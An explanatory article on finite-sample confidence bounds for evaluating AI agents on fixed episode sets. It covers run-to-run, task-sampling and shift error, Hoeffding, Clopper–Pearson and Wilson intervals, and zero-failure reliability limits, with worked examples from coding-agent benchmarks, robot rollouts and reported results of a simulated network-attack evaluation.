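# Finite-sample bounds for evaluating AI agents on fixed episode sets

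## What does a score on a fixed set of episodes estimate?

An AI agent is a system that acts over several steps in an environment. A coding agent, for example, opens files, runs commands, reads the output and edits the program. Developers and outside evaluators usually judge an agent by averaging its results on a limited list of test tasks. The list covers a tiny part of what the agent could meet, so the average is only an estimate of its expected score. A finite-sample bound is a limit on the gap between the observed and expected scores. It holds with a stated probability at the actual number of test episodes, whereas many textbook approximations become accurate only as that number grows.

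An evaluator needs to know what a score estimates before computing a bound. Suppose she has 100 programming tasks, each with a code repository, an instruction to fix a fault, and software tests that check the fix. She runs a coding agent once on each task, and it passes 80. Real benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified have this form. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that in SWE-bench Verified the agent receives GitHub issues from popular Python projects and passes only if its change fixes the failing tests without breaking those that already worked.

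### Terms

An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks each action. The rule may be random. Language models normally sample their output, so the same agent can repair a fault on one attempt and miss it on the next. The policy also depends on the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and harness together. If the developer replaces the harness, the 80% score still describes the old system, not the new one.

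A task is a starting situation with an instruction and a scoring rule. An episode, or run, is one complete attempt at a task. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from a network of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, uses "test item" for a task and "trial" for an episode. A seed is a number that determines a program's random draws, so anyone can repeat the draws by reusing it. A fixed episode set is a list of tasks, with seeds where they can be set, that the evaluator chooses before testing and reuses for every agent.

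Each episode receives a score from 0 to 1. For pass/fail tasks the score is 1 or 0, so 80 passes in 100 episodes average to 0.80. The score reflects only what the grader checks. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem in a customer-service benchmark, as the test was written, because it found a loophole in the booking policy, although its solution was better for the user. A bound on the score does not correct for this kind of grading problem.

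The expected score is the average over all tasks and runs that a stated distribution could produce. An agent has one expected score for each distribution, and two distributions matter most. Test episodes come from the test distribution, and episodes in real use come from the deployment distribution. For the coding agent, the test distribution might be "issues filed in popular Python projects", while the deployment distribution is whatever a company's engineers type in, including private code, several programming languages, and instructions that leave out half of the problem.

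### Three claims behind one number

The narrowest claim is about the agent's average on exactly these 100 tasks. If the agent and its environment were deterministic, that average would be 80% and there would be nothing left to estimate. With a random policy, each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another, and the goal is to estimate the mean of the 100 rates. One run per task gives an estimate of this mean however the tasks were chosen, provided that every run starts from a clean copy of the environment and the agent stays the same throughout.

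An evaluator might use the score to claim that the agent would average about 80% on further tasks of the same kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) calls this step generalization and gives three conditions that are jointly sufficient for it. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must also be independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d.), and there must be enough of them for the precision the evaluator wants. Weaker conditions are sometimes sufficient, but the bounds are then wider.

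These conditions concern how the episodes are sampled and how the agent was produced, not how it works internally. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) describe it as a crucial and often overlooked property of testing on random samples that the guarantee needs no structural assumption about the system under test. This is much of the appeal of such bounds for agents, because nobody can describe an agent's internal workings well enough to prove anything from them. They also note that performance under one distribution gives no principled guarantee about behaviour under another.

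*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. The report covers 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks rather than agents, but the same distinction applies to an agent's performance on these 100 tasks and on further tasks like them. According to NIST's summary of the report, the uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the selection of the questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

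Confusing benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy leads to errors in both directions. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the n results divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Suppose the coding agent always passes the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. Its average on the list is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty, yet the formula gives a standard error of 4 percentage points. Those 4 points reflect differences between tasks, which matter only when estimating accuracy on tasks that are not on the list.

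The strongest claim, and usually the one people care about, is that the agent will succeed about 80% of the time in real use. This also requires assuming that the test distribution matches the deployment distribution, or at least that we can limit how much the difference between them changes the score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, takes a model that answered 430 of 500 questions and points out that more questions and tighter intervals improve only the estimate of performance on more questions of the same kind. It gives the example of a coding benchmark whose items came from a popular tutorial site. The scores are stable from run to run and pass every internal check, but the top-scoring models are those that had the site in their training data. A buyer who reads the score as a measure of coding ability is mistaken, and adding a thousand more items from the same site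 would not correct the error.

Even a deliberate attempt to hold the distribution constant can fail. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, the standard benchmark for classifying photographs, by following the original collection procedure. Existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, though their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of images came about. Years of work on the old test images could also have fitted the models to them, but then the drop should have been larger for more recent models, and it was smaller. If it is this hard to keep the task the same for photographs, it is unlikely to be easier for software repairs, though the stable ranking is some reassurance for anyone who only wants to know which of two systems is better.

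### Why a benchmark is rarely a random sample

Drawing tasks at random means first defining a population of tasks, then letting chance decide which ones go on the list. Few benchmarks are built this way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Random sampling played some part in 17.1% of them and was the only method in 7.0%. Another 12.3% relied entirely on conveniently available datasets, and a further 27.0% did so in part. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of these benchmarks don't test agents, and the review stops at 2024, so the shares may differ for current agent evaluations. There is no obvious reason to expect them to be much better, since an agent task with a working environment and a reliable grader takes far more work to build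 than a question.

Hand-picking also biases scores, in a direction that depends on how the tasks are chosen. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures, and to look for more in the bug tracker and support queue. This is sensible engineering, but it fills the list with requests that the agent has already got wrong, so the score will probably be lower than the average over all requests. In the same guide, Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, which raises the score by excluding the vague requests that real users make. Bean and colleagues give an example from mathematics. An exam without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it do not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

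*SQBench* (2026) describes its benchmark's 220 workplace tasks for agents as abstractions of work patterns, not as a statistically representative sample of organizational processes, occupations or deployments. It interprets its industry-specific results only as performance within the task set.

A hand-picked list still supports the claim about its own tasks. To make a claim about further tasks, the evaluator has to assume that the list is as good as a random draw from some population of similar tasks. NIST observes that evaluators often want to treat benchmark questions as representative of a larger set, and considers generalized accuracy a reasonable measure in that case. The assumption is defensible for modelling, but it depends heavily on what counts as "similar", and Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that nobody can test the i.i.d. assumption directly. Under this assumption, the calculation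 describes roughly how far the score would move if the same people compiled another list in the same way. This is useful, but weaker than a guarantee about a population that exists independently of them.

### Run-to-run, task-sampling and shift error

The three claims correspond to three quantities, and the distance between the observed score and performance in real use splits exactly along them. Let the evaluator run each of n tasks m times. Write S_obs for the average of the nm observed scores, S_set for the average she would get on the same n tasks after endlessly many runs, S_test for the expected score under the test distribution and S_dep for the expected score under the deployment distribution, with the same scoring rule throughout. Then

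S_obs − S_dep = (S_obs − S_set) + (S_set − S_test) + (S_test − S_dep).

The first bracket is run-to-run error, which arises because the same agent scores differently on repeated runs of the same task. The second is task-sampling error, which arises because the set holds only some of the tasks it could have included. The third is shift error, the difference between the two expected scores. It arises when real users bring different tasks, or bring the same tasks into an environment that responds differently.

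Suppose the coding agent's long-run average is 78% on the 100 tasks, 75% on all issues of the kind the list came from, and 60% in a company's daily use. The observed 80% then overstates the daily-use average by 20 points, of which 2 are run-to-run error, 3 are task-sampling error and 15 are shift error. These errors can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. For example, a list made up of past failures could have a negative shift error that offsets the positive run-to-run error from a lucky run.

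More runs per task reduce only the run-to-run error, while more tasks, if they are fresh random draws, also reduce the task-sampling error. Neither reduces the shift error, which would still be 15 points with a million test episodes. An evaluator can usually add runs more easily than tasks, so the statistical error that remains tends to be task-sampling error. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) reach this conclusion for models trained on problems with automatically checkable answers. They find that with enough runs per task, their bound depends mainly on the choice of tasks.

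The literature uses confusing names for these parts. In *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) divide the gap into an "intrinsic" error from having finitely many episodes and an "external" error from a changed environment. Zhu and colleagues use "intrinsic" for the randomness of the model's own output and "extrinsic" for the choice of tasks, so "external" and "extrinsic" mean different things even though they look like synonyms. Zhu and colleagues also write m for the number of tasks and n for the number of runs, the reverse of the notation above.

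| Part of the gap | Remedy | Name in Wang and colleagues | Name in Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run error | more runs or more tasks | part of "intrinsic" | "intrinsic" |
| Task-sampling error | more tasks | part of "intrinsic" | "extrinsic" |
| Shift error | test episodes closer to real use | "external" | outside their two-part split |

### How to read "with probability at least 1 − δ"

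Under a standard finite-sample bound, the observed score lies within some distance of the expected score with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the probability that the bound fails, often 0.05. For 100 independent episodes and a policy fixed in advance, a formula from Wang and colleagues gives a distance of 13.6 percentage points at δ = 0.05.

The probability refers to the random draw of episodes. If 1,000 evaluators each drew their own 100 tasks from the test distribution and ran the same agent on them, their scores would vary. One might see 76 passes and another 83. If each reported her score plus or minus 13.6 percentage points, on average at least 950 of the 1,000 ranges would contain the agent's expected score. An evaluator with 80 passes would report a range from 66.4% to 93.6%, but she couldn't tell from her result whether that range contains the expected score.

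The 95% describes the random draw of episodes, not the agent's expected score, which is a fixed number. Once the draw is over, the bound therefore does not mean there is a 95% chance that the expected score lies between 66.4% and 93.6%. To assign a probability to that range, the evaluator would have to add what she believed before the test. If she had good reason to expect about 70%, she would suspect a lucky draw and favour the lower end of the range. The bound does not depend on such beliefs, so it is the same for a colleague who expected 90%.

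On this reading, δ covers bad luck in the draw but not the chance that an assumption is false. If the authors hand-picked the tasks, the probability can refer only to the randomness of the runs. In the definition that Wu and colleagues use, the model stays fixed throughout the evaluation and the guarantee holds for each model separately, so the 95% does not apply when an evaluator tests twenty agents and then reports only the best.

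The tasks in a fixed episode set are drawn only once, when the authors compile the list, so every agent later tested on it gets the same 100 tasks. If those tasks are easier on average than the distribution they were drawn from, all of these agents may look better than they are, and repeated runs will not correct this.

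## How far can the true success rate lie from the observed one?

An agent is easiest to evaluate when its developer finishes it before the test and leaves it unchanged, and when the episodes do not influence one another. The example is again the coding agent that passed 80 of 100 tasks. The quantity to bound is S_test if the tasks were drawn at random, and S_set if someone picked them by hand. The formulas are largely the same for both, so S stands for either one below.

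### Hoeffding's bound

The simplest general bound comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It applies to the average of n independent values that all lie in a known range of length M. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the average differs from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²/M²). Scores lie between 0 and 1, so M = 1.

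The proof starts from Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 or more at most 5% of the time. Add up how far the n scores exceed their expected values, multiply this total by a positive number λ, and take the exponential. The result is never negative, and it becomes very large when the agent has a lucky test. Markov's inequality then gives

P(S_obs − S ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) · E[e^(λ · total excess)].

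Because the episodes are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of n factors, one per episode. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) for any score between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution. The 8 reflects the fact that the variance of such a score cannot exceed 1/4. The right-hand side is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). This is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same argument applies to unlucky tests, which doubles the probability. Setting 2e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the half-width

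ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

For 80 passes in 100, this gives a range of 66% to 94% at δ = 0.05. The half-width shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. A half-width of 5 points takes 738 episodes, and 2 points takes 4,612. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra episodes than narrowing the range. At 100 episodes, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence widens the range from ±13.6 to ±19.5 points.

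The proof does not depend on how the agent works or how many steps an episode takes. The scores must be independent but need not share one distribution, so the tasks can differ in difficulty. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) rely on the same generality for robots in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. They treat a simulator as an elaborate random number generator, and their bounds depend only on the results, the number of rollouts (their word for episodes) and the permitted error rate.

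The disadvantage of Hoeffding's bound is its width, because the factor e^(λ²/8) covers the worst case, an agent that passes half the time. The variance of a single pass/fail score is 0.25 for that agent, 0.16 at a pass rate of 80%, and about 0.02 at 98%, but Hoeffding's half-width is the same for all three.

### Exact intervals for pass/fail scores

With pass/fail scores, the evaluator knows more than the range of possible scores. If every episode has the same chance p of success, as with tasks drawn at random, the number of passes follows the binomial distribution, and she can calculate the probability of any result for any p. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, contains every value of p that remains plausible given the result. Its lower end is 70.8%, the p at which 80 or more passes in 100 would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is 87.3%, the p at which 80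 or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time. This interval is about 16.5 points wide, compared with 27 for Hoeffding's, and it also holds with probability at least 95%.

Statisticians call this interval exact because it comes from the binomial distribution itself, not an approximation. Its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate, is usually somewhat above 95%, because passes come in whole numbers and the calculation has to round toward higher coverage. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager note that most of the popular alternatives do not guarantee 95% coverage, and that the one-sided version cannot be improved without adding artificial randomness. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the interval for the probability of harmful output, where the lower limit is zero if no harmful output appears.

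On a hand-picked list, each task has its own success rate, so the number of passes is not exactly binomial. Ye (2026) shows in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* that Hoeffding and exact-binomial limits remain valid for the average over the list, although the exact-binomial ones need a fallback in some edge cases. Both kinds of limit are wider than necessary. Suppose the coding agent succeeds 99% of the time on 75 of the tasks and 23% of the time on the other 25. Its average is still 80%, but the standard deviation of that average over repeated tests is 2.3 points, while the binomial formula gives 4.0.

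An evaluator with one run per task can't exploit this, because her results look the same whether the rates are all 80% or a mixture of 99% and 23%. She needs repeated runs. Ye uses them to compare the observed variation with what each candidate mixture of success rates would produce. In simulations with 128 runs per task, the resulting intervals had a median width 0.60 times that of a simpler variance-based method with the same guarantee. On real runs, the guarantee for every possible list still made them wider than those of an approximate method with no finite-sample guarantee.

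### Graded scores that vary little

Some evaluators give partial credit, for example the share of software tests that a repair passes. Such scores are not binomial, and Hoeffding's bound ignores how closely they cluster. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, gave improved constants for a bound that uses the variation in the data. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, states it for n independent, identically distributed scores between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected score exceeds the observed average by less than

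√(2v·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where v is the sample variance. The formula covers one direction, so for a two-sided interval the evaluator applies it twice with δ/2 in place of δ. The square-root term is small when the scores vary little. The other term is a correction that stays even if all the scores are identical, but it falls in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the square-root term.

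With 1,000 episodes whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the empirical Bernstein bound has a two-sided 95% half-width of 2.0 points, compared with 4.3 for Hoeffding's. With 100 such episodes, the half-widths are nearly equal, at 13.3 and 13.6 points, because the correction term in the empirical Bernstein bound is 10.3 points by itself.

The empirical Bernstein bound is a poor choice for the running example. With 80 passes in 100 episodes, its half-width is 22 points, and at that pass rate it is narrower than Hoeffding's bound only above about 3,500 episodes. Pass/fail evaluations can use the Clopper–Pearson interval instead. The empirical Bernstein bound is useful for graded scores on large episode sets, but sets that large are uncommon in agent evaluations because each episode is expensive.

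### Where the normal approximation fails

Most published error bars instead rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. They extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. For 80 passes in 100, this gives 72% to 88%, close to the exact interval. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept this method for benchmarks with thousands of examples but argue against it for those with fewer than a few hundred.

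The problem comes from estimating the standard error as √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed pass rate. If the agent passes every episode, this estimate is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. If it passes nearly every episode, the interval extends beyond 100%, as it does with 17, 18 or 19 passes out of 20. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a 20-question benchmark, in which agents spell out words with 26 single-letter tools, and a 15-question mathematics competition.

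They also measured coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often at smaller sizes. Bootstrap intervals, made by resampling the observed results many times, also fell short of 95% coverage.

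The 92.5% coverage is an average over all success rates, and coverage is worse near 0% and 100%. An agent with a true rate of 98% passes all 100 tasks in about 13% of tests. In each of those tests, the normal interval is the single point 100%, which excludes the true rate, so coverage at this rate is at most 87%. Developers often want to show that an agent is very reliable, and evaluators of dangerous capabilities often look at rates close to zero, so both often work where the normal approximation is worst.

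Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson too conservative and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts from a uniform prior. The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but computes the standard error at each candidate rate rather than at the observed rate. Both methods came close to their nominal coverage on average in the simulations, but the Wilson interval does badly at some rates. With ten runs and a true success rate of 1.7%, the agent succeeds at least once in about 16% of tests, and the Wilson interval then lies entirely above the true rate. Good average coverage is probably enough for comparing products, but for a decision about safety, Clopper–Pearson's guaranteed coverage seems worth having an interval a few percentage points wider.

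The 95% intervals below, in percent, show how much the choice of method matters.

| Passes | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Normal | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 66–94 | 71–87 | 71–87 | 72–88 | 58–100 |
| 98 of 100 | 84–100 | 93–99.8 | 93–99 | 95–101 | 84–100 |
| 3 of 10 | 0–73 | 7–65 | 11–60 | 2–58 | 0–100 |
| 6 of 10 | 17–100 | 26–88 | 31–83 | 30–90 | 0–100 |

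### A simulated network attack, ten runs at a time

The ten-run results come from a real evaluation using "The Last Ones", the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed it in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

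A true success rate of 45% is compatible with both results, even though the observed rate doubled within weeks. The Clopper–Pearson intervals are about 7–65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26–88% for the later one. Ten trials per condition are common in robotics too. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) bases every success rate on ten trials and lists the Wilson intervals for all eleven possible outcomes, the narrowest of which are 28 percentage points wide.

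Overlapping intervals do not settle whether two rates differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test takes the total of 9 successes in 20 attempts as fixed. If the two checkpoints were equally good, every way of distributing those successes over the attempts would be equally likely. A split at least as uneven as 3 to 6 would then occur in 37% of cases (two-sided p ≈ 0.37), so the result is negligible evidence against equal ability. With the older checkpoint at 3 successes in 10, the newer one would have needed 9 in 10 to bring p below 0.05. With 40 attempts each, the same success rates (12 and 24 successes) would have given p ≈ 0.01.

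Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is strict, especially with small samples. Their Bayesian method computes the probability that one model is better than the other. With uniform priors, the probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate is 90%. This doesn't contradict the p-value of 0.37. Someone who must choose between the checkpoints should choose the newer one, but ten attempts each are too few to establish that it improved, let alone that its success rate doubled.

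AISI had other reasons to call the newer checkpoint stronger. That checkpoint completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done so before, including the earlier checkpoint. AISI warns against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability. Its claim that a model can complete the attack needs no interval, because one genuine success shows that it's possible.

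The average number of completed steps is no more precise. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of 32 steps over ten runs, and Hoeffding's bound allows a true average anywhere from 8 to 32. The empirical Bernstein bound is useless here whatever the individual results were, because its correction term alone exceeds the score's full range.

All of these intervals also refer to one simulated network, with n = 1 and m = 10, so they cover only run-to-run error. The success rate also applies only to the set-up tested. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt and expects that a larger budget would improve the results. The network had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have triggered an alarm. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has network access, but says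 it cannot be sure whether the model can attack well-defended ones.

### The whole distribution of performance

Two agents with the same average score can differ in ways that matter to a user. One might do moderately well in every episode, while the other does very well in most and disastrously in a few. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) bounds the whole distribution of scores for robots that learn from human demonstrations, which researchers commonly test with fewer than 50 rollouts.

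For a graded score, the method starts from the cumulative distribution, which gives for every threshold the share of episodes that score at or below it. The evaluator plots this curve for her test episodes and raises it by a fixed amount, chosen so that with probability at least 1 − δ the true curve lies nowhere above the raised one. A standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, gives an amount of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is 19 percentage points for 40 episodes at 95% confidence. If 10% of the test episodes scored at or below one half, then at most 29% of all episodes would, and the same 19-point margin holds at every other threshold simultaneously. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues use an exact calculation that always gives a smaller amount.

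For pass/fail scores, randomization gives a tighter lower limit than Clopper–Pearson. The evaluator adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of passes. The result is no longer restricted to whole numbers, so the limit can hold with exactly the chosen probability. The drawback is that two laboratories with identical results will report slightly different limits.

They checked both methods on five simulated manipulation tasks, after changing the colour of an object or the background so that the robots faced conditions they had not trained on. For each task they computed 100 bounds, each from 40 rollouts, and compared them with an estimate of the true distribution from 1,000 rollouts. The nominal 95% bounds held in 90% to 97% of cases for pass/fail scores and in 91% to 97% for graded ones. If the true coverage is 95%, the probability of a count of 90 or fewer out of 100 is about 3%,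 so one such result among ten is not alarming. It would have been hard to predict which colours mattered. Making a can lime green hurt performance badly, while making a cube blue made little difference.

They also tested a physical robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 4 of 50 rollouts with a second red object on the table, and in 38 of 50 with objects of other colours. The 95% lower limits were 3.5% and 64.1% respectively. A user who requires a success rate of 60% could therefore accept the robot for tables without other red objects, but the lower limit exceeds that requirement by only 4.1 percentage points, although the observed rate was 76%.

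To compare two robot policies, RT-2 and VC-1, they computed a lower limit on RT-2's success rate and an upper limit on VC-1's, each at 97.5% confidence, so that both limits hold with probability at least 95%. RT-2's lower limit was above VC-1's upper limit in all three settings, so they concluded that RT-2 was better in each. The same method does not show which of the two Mythos checkpoints is better, because the upper limit for the earlier one (65%) is far above the lower limit for the later one (26%).

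These bounds assume that rollouts are independent and conditions stay constant. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues advise evaluators to write down the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing starting positions before they begin. Testing until enough successes have come in violates these assumptions, as does a change in lighting at sunset.

### Worst cases and safety tests

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager bound four measures of a policy's cost: the average, the probability of failure, the value at risk and the conditional value at risk. The value at risk is the cost that a chosen share of episodes does not exceed, and the conditional value at risk is the average cost of the episodes that exceed it.

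To bound the value at risk, the evaluator sorts the test episodes by cost and uses the binomial distribution to choose which episode's cost to report. Suppose she runs a coding agent 100 times and wants a cost that at least 90% of all runs will stay within. At 95% confidence, that is the cost of the 96th cheapest run. This bound holds even if there is no limit on what a run could cost. Bounds on the average and the conditional value at risk require a known maximum cost, because a very rare and enormously expensive run could raise either quantity without appearing in the test. To bound the average, the evaluator replaces the cheapest results with the maximum cost and then takes the average. With 100 runs at 95% confidence, she replaces the cheapest 12%.

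The bounds were tested in simulations of three walking and swimming robots. Each bound was computed from 100 rollouts with δ = 0.2, and this was repeated 1,000 times with fresh rollouts. All four bounds held at least as often as guaranteed. The bounds on the value at risk and the failure probability were close to the true values, but those on the average and the conditional value at risk were rather loose. It may therefore be easier to guarantee that 70% of runs will stay below some cost than to bound the average cost tightly.

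Any of these bounds can serve as a safety test, in which the evaluator accepts a policy only if the upper limit on its risk is below a threshold. An unsafe policy then passes with probability at most δ. One experiment applied this test to a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep its body within a set range of heights for the whole rollout, with probability at least 70%. Each of 20 randomly generated policies was tested 1,000 times, with 10 rollouts per test and δ = 0.2. No policy that violated the requirement passed more than 20% of the time.

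A test this small also rejects many good policies. With 10 rollouts, the rule accepts a policy only if it has at most one failure. A policy that meets the height condition 80% of the time, well above the requirement, has two or more failures in 62% of tests, and the evaluator then rejects it. She rejects a policy with a 90% success rate about a quarter of the time. More rollouts reduce these mistaken rejections. If nearly all the candidates are unsafe, most of the accepted ones may be too, so the limit on false acceptance does not guarantee that at most 20% of accepted policies are unsafe.

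Their last experiment drops the condition that the policy is fixed before testing. They generated 20 plans for a simulated robot hand to turn an egg of uncertain weight and friction, ran each plan 30 times, and kept the one with the lowest bound on its cost. The chosen plan's bound failed in more than the permitted 20% of 500 repetitions, because the lowest of 20 bounds tends to come from a lucky set of runs. The failure rate returned to the permitted level when they computed each plan's bound with a failure probability of about 1.1% instead of 20%.

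## Can a clean test record rule out rare failures?

Safety evaluators often test for something that should never happen, such as a coding agent deleting files unrelated to its task. The best possible result is a clean record, meaning n episodes with no failures. Evaluators can use a clean record to put an upper bound on the agent's failure rate, but that bound is usually far above the rates that matter once the agent is used millions of times.

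### Zero failures in n episodes

Let p be the probability that an episode ends in failure. If the episodes are independent, the agent gets through all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The evaluator can rule out every p for which this probability is below δ, because a clean record would then have been too unlikely. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)^n = δ, so the limit is

p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

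If an agent completes n test episodes without a failure, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − δ^(1/n), with confidence 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05 this is close to 3/n, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, much faster than Hoeffding's bound, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. After 300 episodes without a failure, the Clopper–Pearson limit is 0.99% and the one-sided Hoeffding limit is 7.1%.

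An agent that fails 0.99% of the time would produce about 9,900 failures in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 episodes without a failure at 95% confidence, and about 69,000 at 99.9%. Agents that meet this limit will often fail the test anyway. An agent that fails once in 20,000 episodes, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 episodes. More episodes do not reduce shift error, so these bounds do not cover failures that occur only under conditions missing from the tests.

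### The argument from software reliability

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is not unreasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

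*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to verify by testing that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

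Developers normally repair a program when it fails, and reliability growth models use the falling failure rate to estimate the latest version's reliability. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first and the sixth repair. According to the model, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident that it hasn't except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. Likewise, a developer who retrains an agent after a failure cannot simply count the old version's clean episodes toward the new version's record.

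Testing time is less of a problem for agents than for flight control, because it depends on the number of inputs, and flight-control software handles ten or more per second. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input per month would need only 16 days of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. Evaluators can also run many copies of an agent in parallel, but agent episodes are slow and cost money. At $10 each, the 29,956 episodes would cost about $300,000 for one version of the agent. A large developer could afford to test for a limit of 1 in 10,000, but a limit of one in a billion would take about 3 billion clean episodes.

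### What prior evidence can add

An evaluator knows something about the agent before she tests it. She may have results from earlier versions or know how the developer trained it. She can use Bayesian statistics to combine this knowledge with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach, but they find that it leaves most of the gap open. They describe the observer's prior belief about the failure rate by two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is then

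((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

If an observer starts from a form of complete ignorance and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system then has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has, so it takes a billion failure-free hours to establish a median time to failure of a billion hours. An observer who wants to conclude that the median is a million hours after a test of only 1,000 must essentially have believed that before the test.

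Suppose an evaluator's prior belief is equivalent to having already seen some number of clean agent episodes. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, she needs a total of 29,956 clean episodes, counting those in her prior. If her test consists of 300 clean episodes, her prior must account for the other 29,656. That prior alone would have made her 94.8% confident, so the test added almost nothing.

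A clean test record is much more informative under a prior that rules out failure rates just above zero. Suppose an evaluator has good reason to think that the agent either never fails (80% likely) or fails 1% of the time. After 300 clean episodes, the probability that it never fails rises from 80% to 99%. If the alternative were a failure rate of 0.1%, the probability would rise only to 84%. The first result depends on the evaluator having ruled out rates between 0 and 1% before the test, which requires knowing something about how the failures arise.

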